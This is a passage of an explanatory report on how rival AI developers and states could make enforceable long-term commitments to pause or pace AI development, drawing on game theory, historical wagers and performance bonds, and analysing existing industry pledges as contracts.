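# Designing enforceable long-term commitments between rival AI developers and states

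## Why rivals cannot rely on promises alone

A commitment here is a promise about future conduct that runs for a year or more. Rival AI companies or rival governments might exchange promises about how fast, and how carefully, they develop powerful AI models. Each side may be willing to hold back if the others do, but each has grounds to doubt that they will. A commitment is credible when the other side has reason to expect the promisor to keep it. Credibility is the main difficulty, because the reasons for keeping a promise can weaken between signing it and having to carry it out.

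The possible parties are states, above all the United States and China, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba. In practice, companies and states are not clearly separate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, note that the US government has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, and that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to American state power. A rival government may well treat a company's actions as those of its home state.

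These promises could take several forms. A compute limit caps the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A developer could also promise not to proceed until a model passes evaluations, which test what it can do or how it behaves. Or it could promise to pause building more capable models for a time. The heads of several American developers have publicly endorsed a slower pace, but an endorsement leaves them free to change course.

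### The prisoner's dilemma

Analyses of such promises usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game from the early 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. In the AI version, two developers each choose whether to pause or to race. The numbers below are the developers' payoffs for each outcome, with the first developer's listed first.

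| | Second pauses | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are conventionally called temptation (T = 5, for racing alone), reward (R = 3, for pausing together), punishment (P = 1, for racing together) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0, for pausing alone). Racing earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so it is the better choice either way. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Promising each other beforehand to pause changes none of these payoffs, so it gives neither side a reason to behave differently.

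Repetition can change that. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. And suppose each developer follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: pause as long as the other has always paused, and after the first breach race for good. A developer that keeps its promise receives R every year, a stream worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it receives T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays when

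R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two developers that each value next year at least half as much as this year can sustain a pause without a court or treaty, because whichever breaks it would lose the other's restraint.

Under this condition, a lasting pause is possible but not guaranteed, because permanent racing is also stable. Pausing against a rival that always races only leaves you worse off. The result also depends on the game having no known last round. If everyone knows that a pause ends after five years, with nothing to follow, neither side has any future restraint to lose in year five, so both race. Both can foresee this in year four, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy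 reports, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. A fixed-term commitment is still likely to be weakest near its end.

### How an AI race strains the condition

Shopkeepers and their regular customers can sustain cooperation through repeated dealings because neither expects to defeat the other permanently, whereas rival AI developers might. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one side gains an irreversible lead, which ends the game. That risk reduces the value of future cooperation just as discounting does. A developer with an annual discount factor of 0.9 and an 80% chance that the game continues therefore behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

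Cooperation can still survive this, since 0.72 is above the threshold of 0.5. But the same race is likely to raise the temptation to defect as well. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78, and cooperation narrowly fails because 0.72 is now too low.

| Effective discount factor | Keep the promise | Break it, T = 5 | Break it, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
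| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.72 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |

Only in the bottom right cell does breaking the promise pay. Neither the shorter future nor the larger temptation would do it alone.

This arithmetic leaves out the value of winning. The omission matters only if racing and pausing give a developer different chances of final victory, because otherwise that value adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Racing presumably improves the chances, so part of the value belongs in T, which is one reason to think 10 is more accurate than 5.

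The calculation may even be too optimistic, because grim trigger assumes that the injured party can still retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future interaction doesn't make it safe for either to trust the other, because whoever is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. An AI lead that let one side permanently disable the other would create the same problem.

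Secrecy also makes the condition harder to meet. If a breach stays hidden for n years, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the requirement becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At an effective factor of 0.72 and the original temptation of 5, a pause survives a two-year delay in detection (0.52 against 0.5) but fails at three years (0.37). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a richer model. In their model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a shared risk of disaster appears once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately and the risk stays below a ceiling, the threat of permanent racing sustains a slower pace exactly when both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing each other. When progress stays hidden inside the company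 until deployment, pacing survives over an intermediate range of risk only if the lag is short enough.

There are serious arguments that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low risk of disaster leaves racing as the only outcome, an intermediate risk allows either racing or pacing, and a high enough risk rules out an unconditional race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so the rounds taken singly present no dilemma. The dilemma arises because risk accumulates. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13%.

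*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to two states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control of such a system would be harmful enough, each prefers to halt whatever the other does. If they expect somewhat less harm, the problem is trust, because each would halt if it were sure the other would too. In other cases, the leader halts while the laggard races, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the payoffs more directly, arguing that racing may bring less than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too.

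These models affect how an agreement should be designed. If the problem is trust, good verification (checking that the other party is doing what it promised) may be nearly enough, and heavy penalties would add little. But which game the parties are in depends on how much each fears catastrophe, which outsiders cannot observe and which can change with a new government or chief executive. Roussel and colleagues themselves find that there is currently limited room for a moratorium. It seems prudent to draft agreements on the assumption that the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma.

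### When full information is not enough

So far the payoffs have stayed the same from year to year. Long commitments are harder because the parties' relative strength can change while the promise is in force, which can make a bargain fail even if they hide nothing from each other.

Fearon starts from the idea that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each has private information and an incentive to bluff. They may also face what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but at least one would have an incentive to renege and no authority above states can hold them to it. Before 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive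 attack. Fearon argues that the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage whatever its original intentions.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general mechanism, which is easier to see with numbers. Two states with a discount factor of 0.9 are dividing something worth 1 a year. A war would destroy a tenth of its value. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

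The declining state can expect 0.45 a year from fighting now (half of 0.9), worth 4.5 in total. A permanent split of 0.46 for the declining state and 0.54 for the rising one would leave both better off than war. Next year, however, the rising state could expect 0.63 a year from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.54, and the declining state would be left with 0.37. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year as compensation, the declining state would collect only 1 + 3.33 = 4.33, less than the 4.5 it can expect from fighting now. Both sides know all these numbers, and neither is mistaken about the other's motives.

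Under Powell's condition, a bargain breaks when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure by force. If the states are very patient and war would destroy a tenth of the value at stake, the bargain breaks when one side's chance of winning jumps by more than about 11 percentage points.

A power shift here means a change in relative strength that gives a rival reason to break a promise it would otherwise keep. Advanced AI could produce an unusually large one. Patell and Guest point out that a country with a decisive lead in AI might stop caring about its reputation, because other states would have few ways left to punish it, and that sums of money that look enormous now could look trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. But they add that rivals will probably be unsure whether such a lead is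 possible, who will get it, and how long it would last, so reassurance that falls short of certainty may still prevent a conflict. Fearon doubts that fear of a future power shift often causes wars on its own.

Inspections can show what the other side is doing today, but they cannot by themselves remove its incentive to break the promise later. Rivals can also partly choose how fast power shifts between them. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may spare it an attack. A compute limit, if something enforces it, can slow the growth of any lead and keep each year's shift in power small enough for the rest of the bargain to survive.

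### Where enforcement can come from

Courts can enforce a contract between two companies in the same country by ordering the one in breach to pay damages. This works less well for AI than for most commerce, because damages do not undo a lead gained by breaking the contract. It hardly works at all between the United States and China, because no court can compel either country to comply.

The parties can retaliate against a breach without a court, and cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat that they will. But retaliation comes after the breach, which may leave the victim unable to retaliate.

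The remaining option is a stake posted in advance, which a party hands over while it is still weak enough to need the deal and loses if it breaks its promise. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000) discusses such "hostages for performance" as an extension of the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the failing case above, where breaking the promise was worth 12.6 and keeping it 10.7, an immediate forfeit of about 1.9 on the same scale would close the gap, though putting a real price on that figure is much harder. Patell and Guest consider posted assets among the more promising signals available to states, because they do not depend on voters punishing a leader who cheats a foreign rival, or on other countries keeping their leverage. Patell and Guest also warn that states have little experience with such arrangements and that the gains from cheating may exceed any stake a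 government would post.

Posted stakes also remove the need for anyone strong enough to punish a cheat, because an outsider already holds the stake and needs only a verdict to transfer it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about bargains between future AI systems, suggests that the parties would more readily accept a central body that only verifies commitments than one that also punishes violations.

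A promise does not include the means to enforce or revise it, so a designer has to add them. In escrow, an independent third party holds the stake and releases it under agreed conditions. The terms must also deal with counterparty risk, the risk that the other party cannot or will not do what it promised when it is due. A resolution authority is the person or body that decides whether a party broke its promise. An agreement meant to last for years in a field that changes this fast will also need rules from the start for renegotiation, which means changing the terms by agreement after the commitment has begun.

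## What multi-year wagers show about contract terms

People who bet on events years away face this drafting problem on a smaller scale. Either side may lose interest or run out of money before the bet ends, or dispute the result, and the law offers little help. Their agreements are also short enough to examine term by term.

### The growth bet of August 2026

In mid-August 2026, five people made a bet on the social network X about whether AI would soon cause explosive economic growth in the United States. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 on explosive growth, against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll.

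Those 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% chance of fast growth. For each dollar staked, the fast-growth side gains $4 if fast growth occurs, with probability p, and loses $1 otherwise, so it breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, or p = 1/5. A bettor should want MacAskill's side if they think fast growth is more likely than that, and Moll's if they think it is less likely. The calculation assumes that losers pay. If the fast-growth side saw a one-in-five chance that its opponents would default, it would break even when 4 × 0.8 × p = 1 − p, and would need to think fast growth about 24% likely.

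The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per head is at least 15% above its previous peak (the highest quarterly figure up to a year earlier). A looser bet on "15% growth by 2033" could have been decided by a slightly good or bad decade, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise output per head by about 15% by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak also excludes recoveries. If output per head fell from 100 to 90 and rebounded to 104 within a year, it would have grown 15.6% from the trough but only 4% from the peak.

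Moll and MacAskill each posted a rule to avoid losing on a technicality. Moll's was the peak rule, which protects the side betting against fast growth. MacAskill's was that the population figure must count only humans, because growth per head would look smaller if official population statistics ever included AI systems.

The figures come from a named series published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles the national accounts. The bet ends as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, possibly years early. Otherwise the sceptics win when the BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033. Because the BEA revises its estimates, a result between 14.5% and 15.5% has to wait for the agency's third estimate. Later revisions never reopen the bet. A first release showing 15.6% would settle it even if the BEA later cut the figure to 14%, a small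 risk of error that the bettors accepted so that the result would be final.

The remaining terms are looser. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter decides, but the bettors left the choice of arbiter for later. By then each side will know which ruling it needs, and the terms include no way to break a deadlock over the appointment. The terms also don't cover the death or bankruptcy of a bettor. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money to "a charity he chooses", but "he" could mean either man.

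The payments are split into three separate bets, one between MacAskill and Moll, one between Albanie and Ho, and one between Cohen and Ho, so a default by Moll would cost only MacAskill. All the sums rise with US consumer prices. At 3% inflation, the $200,000 Ho could owe would grow to about $250,000 by early 2034. Nobody has set any money aside, and reputation is the only thing securing payment.

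### Choosing what to measure

A precise measure can still be a poor one. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price in 1990 was above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was below, Ehrlich would. The real prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

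Ehrlich paid without conceding the argument. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes him as saying the bet "doesn't mean anything". He had some grounds for this. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. The 1980s were among the 15 worst of those periods for the basket. Metal prices respond to recessions, cartels and political upheaval as well as to scarcity, so the start date had a large influence on who won.

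The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *Truth Serum* that a bet gets its force from both sides' consent, so a loser who accepted the measure beforehand cannot later claim to have really won. Consent does settle who owes the money, but it doesn't make metal prices a good measure of scarcity, and parties that adopt a bad measure may keep the agreement without achieving its purpose. Simon had this worry when Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on 15 trends, such as carbon dioxide levels and cropland per person. He refused because he thought the trends were indirect measures of human welfare.

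A bet on AI progress shows how quickly a measure can go wrong in this field. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans across most tasks, within a few years. They bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a given date:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
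- A developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or with computing worth $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed.
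- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. One bet $500 against $500 on the period to January 2026. The other put up $1,500 against $500 on the period to January 2030.

The offer included a page of definitions. If a training cost was disputed, the bettors would take the lowest price among three cloud providers and adjust it for falling hardware prices. If they disagreed about whether a robot qualified, they would email the first author of the paper or video and accept the answer, even though the author had an obvious interest in saying yes.

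The larger mistakes were in the thresholds. In a retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost all of them, and only the dishwashing robot still looked like a sound choice. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. On the existing trend, training runs would pass the compute threshold within about three and a half years. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as difficult and downloaded the problems only after making the bet, finding that most needed only routine calculation. The low earlier score had come from GPT-2, a small and outdated model. In APPS, incorrect programs could pass the tests. The 100,000-mile driving threshold is less than most people drive in a lifetime.

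The bet combined the events in a way that made these errors worse. If each event had an independent 20% chance of happening, the chance of at least two of the seven would be 1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 42%. The events are not independent, since general progress in AI makes most of them more likely, but the example shows how individually unlikely triggers can combine into a much more likely one. Anyone drafting a safety agreement with several alternative triggers should calculate their combined probability before signing.

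Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett had not yet lost under the terms, but thought any win would now rest on a technicality. One winner accepted the early payment but reserved the right to reverse it if the bet turned out the other way. Early settlement worked here because the sums were small and the losers wanted to end the matter.

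Another reader offered to take the bet on the condition that evidence of a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would void it. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had already triggered such a clause by spending months evaluating GPT-4 before release, and the reader who had proposed it wasn't sure. A clause covering unexpected events needs a definition and a judge as much as the main promise does.

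### Who holds the money, and what it earns

Ehrlich and Simon set aside no money to cover their possible losses. *Better lucky than good*, a financial economics analysis of the bet, treats it as a short sale, in which Simon sold a basket of metals that he did not own and would profit if its price fell. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, because a price cannot fall below zero, but Simon's losses had no limit. If the real price of the basket had quadrupled, he would have owed $3,000. With a fixed stake, each side knows from the start the most it can lose.

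Warren Buffett and Protégé Partners, an investment firm, posted their stakes. In December 2007, Buffett bet that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat five funds of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008 to 2017. According to *Warren Buffett's 2017 Shareholder Letter*, each side paid $318,250 for US government bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end. The winner's charity would get the $1 million.

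By November 2012 the price of the bonds had risen so far that holding them to the end would earn only 0.88% a year. The two sides agreed to sell them and buy 11,200 shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company. A fall in the shares could have left less than $1 million for the winning charity, so Buffett promised to make up any shortfall. The winning charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2,222,279. Changing how the stake was invested took the consent of both bettors and a guarantee for the charities, and the test for deciding the wager stayed the same throughout.

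The bet also held when one of the five funds closed in 2017. Buffett calculated that fund's average return over nine years instead of ten, which could not have changed the result because the gap was so wide. The index fund gained 125.8%, and the best of the five funds gained 87.7%. In a close contest, a closure could have started a serious dispute. The public could not have settled it, because the parties kept the funds' names secret and Protégé sent the audited results only to Buffett. Protégé's Ted Seides conceded in May 2017, but the charity still had to wait until the following January to be paid.

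Their wager appeared on Long Bets, a public register of long-term predictions whose standard terms are in the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*. A bet must run for at least two years, at even odds, with each side paying at least $200 at the start. The rules don't allow partial wins, which forces the bettors to write a clear question. If the two disagree about the result, or one has died, the foundation decides. If the winner has died and their chosen charity has closed, the foundation can choose another. The money goes to charity because of laws against wagering, according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, and the foundation keeps part of the investment growth to pay for judging.

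That service is expensive over long periods. The foundation takes half the growth, and *Long Term Bets* (2019) calculates that over 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, this amounts to 41% of the final pot. Low returns on the stake also discourage people from betting at all. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that money in the foundation's fund earns 3% a year and would have earned 7% in the stock market. At even odds, someone with a probability p of winning a bet that lasts t years gains from it only if

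2p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ.

For a two-year bet, p must be above 54%, and for a ten-year bet, above 73%. After about 18 years, even a certain win isn't enough. Buffett's bet avoided much of this cost because its bonds earned 4.56% a year at first, and the bettors kept those bonds out of the foundation's fund. A party to an AI agreement will face the same cost on any stake it posts, so it should care a good deal about what the holder may invest in.

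Posting both stakes does not help a bettor who could never collect, such as Greg Colbourn, who thought advanced AI was likely to cause human extinction. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet that reverses the usual order of payment. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 at once to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supported. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo can direct the payment to an organization of his choice, and the terms name a default recipient in case he dies first.

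Ignoring interest, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%. Grilo carries all the counterparty risk. Assuming that investments would earn a real return of 5% a year, he estimated that he needed to receive at least 60% of what he was owed to do as well as he would by investing the money, and he expected to receive about 90%.

Colbourn looked for ways to give other bettors more security, but each had a flaw. He had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable. Both sides would have to trust an escrow agent, and the money would be tied up. Automated contracts holding cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed. Colbourn wanted money to spend before the danger arrived, and locking up €20,000 to receive €10,000 today would leave him with less to spend.

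A second bet with Colbourn used a legal deed and two repayment dates. The forum user bruce, who describes the bet in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion humans were alive on each date. Splitting the debt gives the lender an early test of the borrower's good faith. The user presents the deed as an improvement on an informal promise but doesn't guarantee that a court would enforce it.

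In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu proposed another way to shorten the wait, offering takers of the AI bet a series of two-year contracts running up to the final date. The drawback for a commitment is that a party can leave at each renewal.

### A checklist of terms

The wagers suggest nine terms that parties to a long agreement should settle before signing. The right-hand column applies each term to an AI developer's promise to limit its training compute.

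| Term | What to settle | In a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who owes the duty, and who inherits it | The developer, its subsidiaries and any later buyer |
| Measured fact | An event, a threshold and a date | A training run above an agreed number of FLOP |
| Data source | Who produces the figure, and which version counts | Chip records or inspections, since no statistics office publishes the figure |
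| Stake | The sum, and the most each side can lose | What the developer forfeits for each breach |
| Holder | Who keeps the stake, and how they may invest it | An escrow agent that neither side controls |
| Judge | A named person or body, and a substitute | A resolution authority in place before any dispute |
| Indexing | What the sums and thresholds should keep pace with | The gain from cheating, and the efficiency of training |
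| Surprises | Missing data, deaths, and events that void the deal | New methods that need less compute for the same ability |
| Early settlement | When the matter closes, and whether it can reopen | When the developer can recover its stake early |

The growth bet fills in most of these rows but has no holder and no named judge. Of these terms, indexing would be the most misleading to copy from a wager. Consumer prices are a sensible guide to what $40,000 will buy in 2034, but they have little to do with what a developer could gain that year by breaking a compute limit, so a stake that only kept up with inflation might soon be too small.

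### From a wager to a performance bond

MacAskill and Moll have little influence over American GDP, whereas a developer that promises to limit its compute controls whether it keeps that promise. The odds in a wager reflect how likely each side thinks an event is. The stakes need only be large enough to make both sides take the question seriously, but the stake in a commitment has to change what a party does. A better model for a commitment is therefore a performance bond, which a builder might forfeit for failing to finish a bridge.

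Bettors sometimes have a little influence over the result. A reader of Grilo's bet pointed out that anyone betting against extinction gains a small extra reason to want AI development slowed. Such influence is usually a problem in a wager, because a bettor could rig the result, but a performance bond relies on the party that posts it having influence over the outcome.

Simply betting on whether a pause will hold would give the developer betting against it more reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, pausing together is worth 3 to each developer and racing alone is worth 5. Suppose the first developer bets 2 that both will pause, and the second bets 2 that they won't. If both pause, the second gets 3 − 2 = 1. If it races while the first pauses, it gets 5 + 2 = 7. The wager raises its gain from cheating from 2 to 6.

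Now suppose instead that each developer posts a bond of 3 with an outsider and loses it by racing.

| | Second pauses | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First races | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each developer now does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Any bond above 2 would achieve this, provided that the judge catches every breach and the holder always pays out. Here the forfeited money goes to a third party. Paying it to the injured developer would compensate it for pausing alone, but would also give each side a reason to accuse the other falsely. Long Bets pays charities for legal reasons, but sending a forfeited bond to a neutral cause could also reduce the incentive to make false accusations.

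When both developers pause, each gets a payoff of 3 and recovers its bond. A wager, by contrast, only moves money from one party to the other, and both sides agree to it because they disagree about the odds. If MacAskill put the chance of fast growth at 35% and Moll put it at 5%, MacAskill would expect to gain 75 cents on every dollar he staked and Moll would expect to gain 75 cents on every four dollars he staked, though they couldn't both be right. Two developers that agree completely about the dangers of AI would have nothing to bet on, but each could still gain a great deal by exchanging bonds.

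Early settlement also has a different effect in a pause agreement than in a bet. When Barnett conceded, he handed over money that he expected to owe anyway, and the bet had served its purpose. A developer that offers to forfeit its bond halfway through a pause is trying to buy its way out. If the agreement allows this, the developer's rival loses the restraint it was counting on, and the bond is only a price for racing. The agreement should therefore state whether forfeiting the bond ends the duty to pause.

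Evidence is also harder to get for a commitment than for a wager. The BEA publishes GDP for reasons unrelated to the growth bet, and neither side can alter the figures. Protégé's audited fund returns were closer to the evidence a commitment needs, because one bettor had to supply them to the other. Under a commitment, the developer supplies its own training records and stands to lose its bond over what they show.

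### How much a reputation can secure

*Long Term Bets* recommends matching the security to the sum and to how much the bettors trust each other. A confirmed email is enough for a small bet with a friend. If the sum is larger or there is less trust, both can pay into a joint investment account, and if there is very little trust, they can use Long Bets. The completed wagers fit this advice. Ehrlich paid $576.07 and Barnett and Besiroglu paid their debts without anyone holding the money, while Buffett and Protégé bought bonds at the start even though both had well-known names to protect. Five people are now relying on reputation for much larger sums. Ho could owe $200,000, and no one will know whether an unsecured promise is enough until the growth bet ends.

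Reputation can secure a debt only while the debtor would lose more by damaging it than by paying. Colbourn said that he valued his public reputation above the sums he was betting, but that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it. He offered to bet as much as $250,000 and had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment. The harm from a damaged reputation doesn't automatically grow with the debt, so a person who can be trusted to pay $1,000 may default on $1 million.

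The value of a good reputation can also fall during the agreement. One reader asked why someone who believed the world would end within four years should care about a damaged reputation, when spending the money might help prevent the disaster. Colbourn answered that he thought doom only about 60% likely and that people who damage what they share with others for short-term gain had caused the problem. The reply may well be sincere, but a lender can't use it as security for a debt. The same problem arises with a developer that expects a permanent lead.

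Reputation works best when outsiders can see whether somebody has paid. In 2034, anyone will be able to look up the GDP figures and ask Ho whether the money was paid. If a developer secretly trains a model above an agreed limit, outsiders may see no sign of it, and the developer's reputation will then survive the breach. Large stakes therefore need a third party to hold the money, as well as reputation, and states have placed far larger sums than these in escrow. The third party in turn needs a judge who can establish what happened, which has been difficult even in prediction markets, where the disputed events are often public.

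## Choosing the parties and the legal form

The parties need an agreement that sets out who owes what to whom before anyone can post a bond or appoint a judge. AI developers have made several public promises about safety and pace. Most of these promises lack a counterparty, a judge or a clear trigger (the event that brings a duty into force), and none requires the developer to place a stake with another party.

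### Existing pledges read as contracts

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that a company training frontier models should have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing all three. The two-page Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

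The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment to a board review is weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

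Dates make these duties easy to check, but the duties only require setting things up, and none of the commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing an engagement letter on December 31 because, as Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The auditor may also start a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against, which the company writes itself.

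The list of signatories would also need work. xAI signed under its own name in September but appears as SpaceX in December because it is now part of that company. A contract would name the legal entity, its parent and its subsidiaries. No Chinese developer is among the six signatories, nor are Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

Anthropic came closer to promising restraint in a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Legally, this is a forecast of Anthropic's own behavior, not addressed to any particular party. It also becomes circular if every developer adopts it. If three developers each promise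 to pause once the other two have, they keep their word whether they all pause or all continue racing. Contracts and treaties can avoid this by taking effect for all parties at once, when the last named party signs. Anthropic's statement also omits terms that the company itself wrote a credible pause must specify, namely "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a firmer promise in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its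 rivals, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. People outside the company can therefore see whether it keeps this promise, which the other pledges don't allow. But the promise covers only access, so Anthropic could race ahead while evaluators watched and still comply fully.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement, since a joint pause is infeasible while rivals refuse to join, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with that statement. A rival that had planned around Anthropic's willingness to pause would have no legal complaint, because Anthropic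 had never promised it anything.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines an older promise in OpenAI's Charter as a possible agreement. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observes that it defines neither which projects qualify nor what counts as close. OpenAI would also be judging a rival's values and prospects, with a strong incentive to judge them unfavourably. A court could do little to enforce the clause, because its terms are left to be agreed later. OpenAI has since proposed limits on how capable models may become, which would at least require a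 way to measure capability.

| Pledge | Who could demand performance | Trigger | Who decides whether the promisor kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody, by legal right | Calendar dates for setting up, none for results | Each company's own auditor and board |
| Anthropic's pause statement | Nobody | Other frontier developers verifiably slowing or pausing | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No rival | None needed, since the duty already applies | Evaluators can report what they see |
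| "Stop competing" clause | An unnamed future project, perhaps | A rival "close to" AGI | OpenAI |

### Four legal forms

The same duty to pause can be set out in separate pledges, a contract between companies, separate contracts with a common auditor, a statute, or a treaty. The table gives the usual legal position for each, assuming US law for all but treaties.

| Form | Who can sue | Who still owes the duty after a merger or a change of government | Who can walk away |
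|---|---|---|---|
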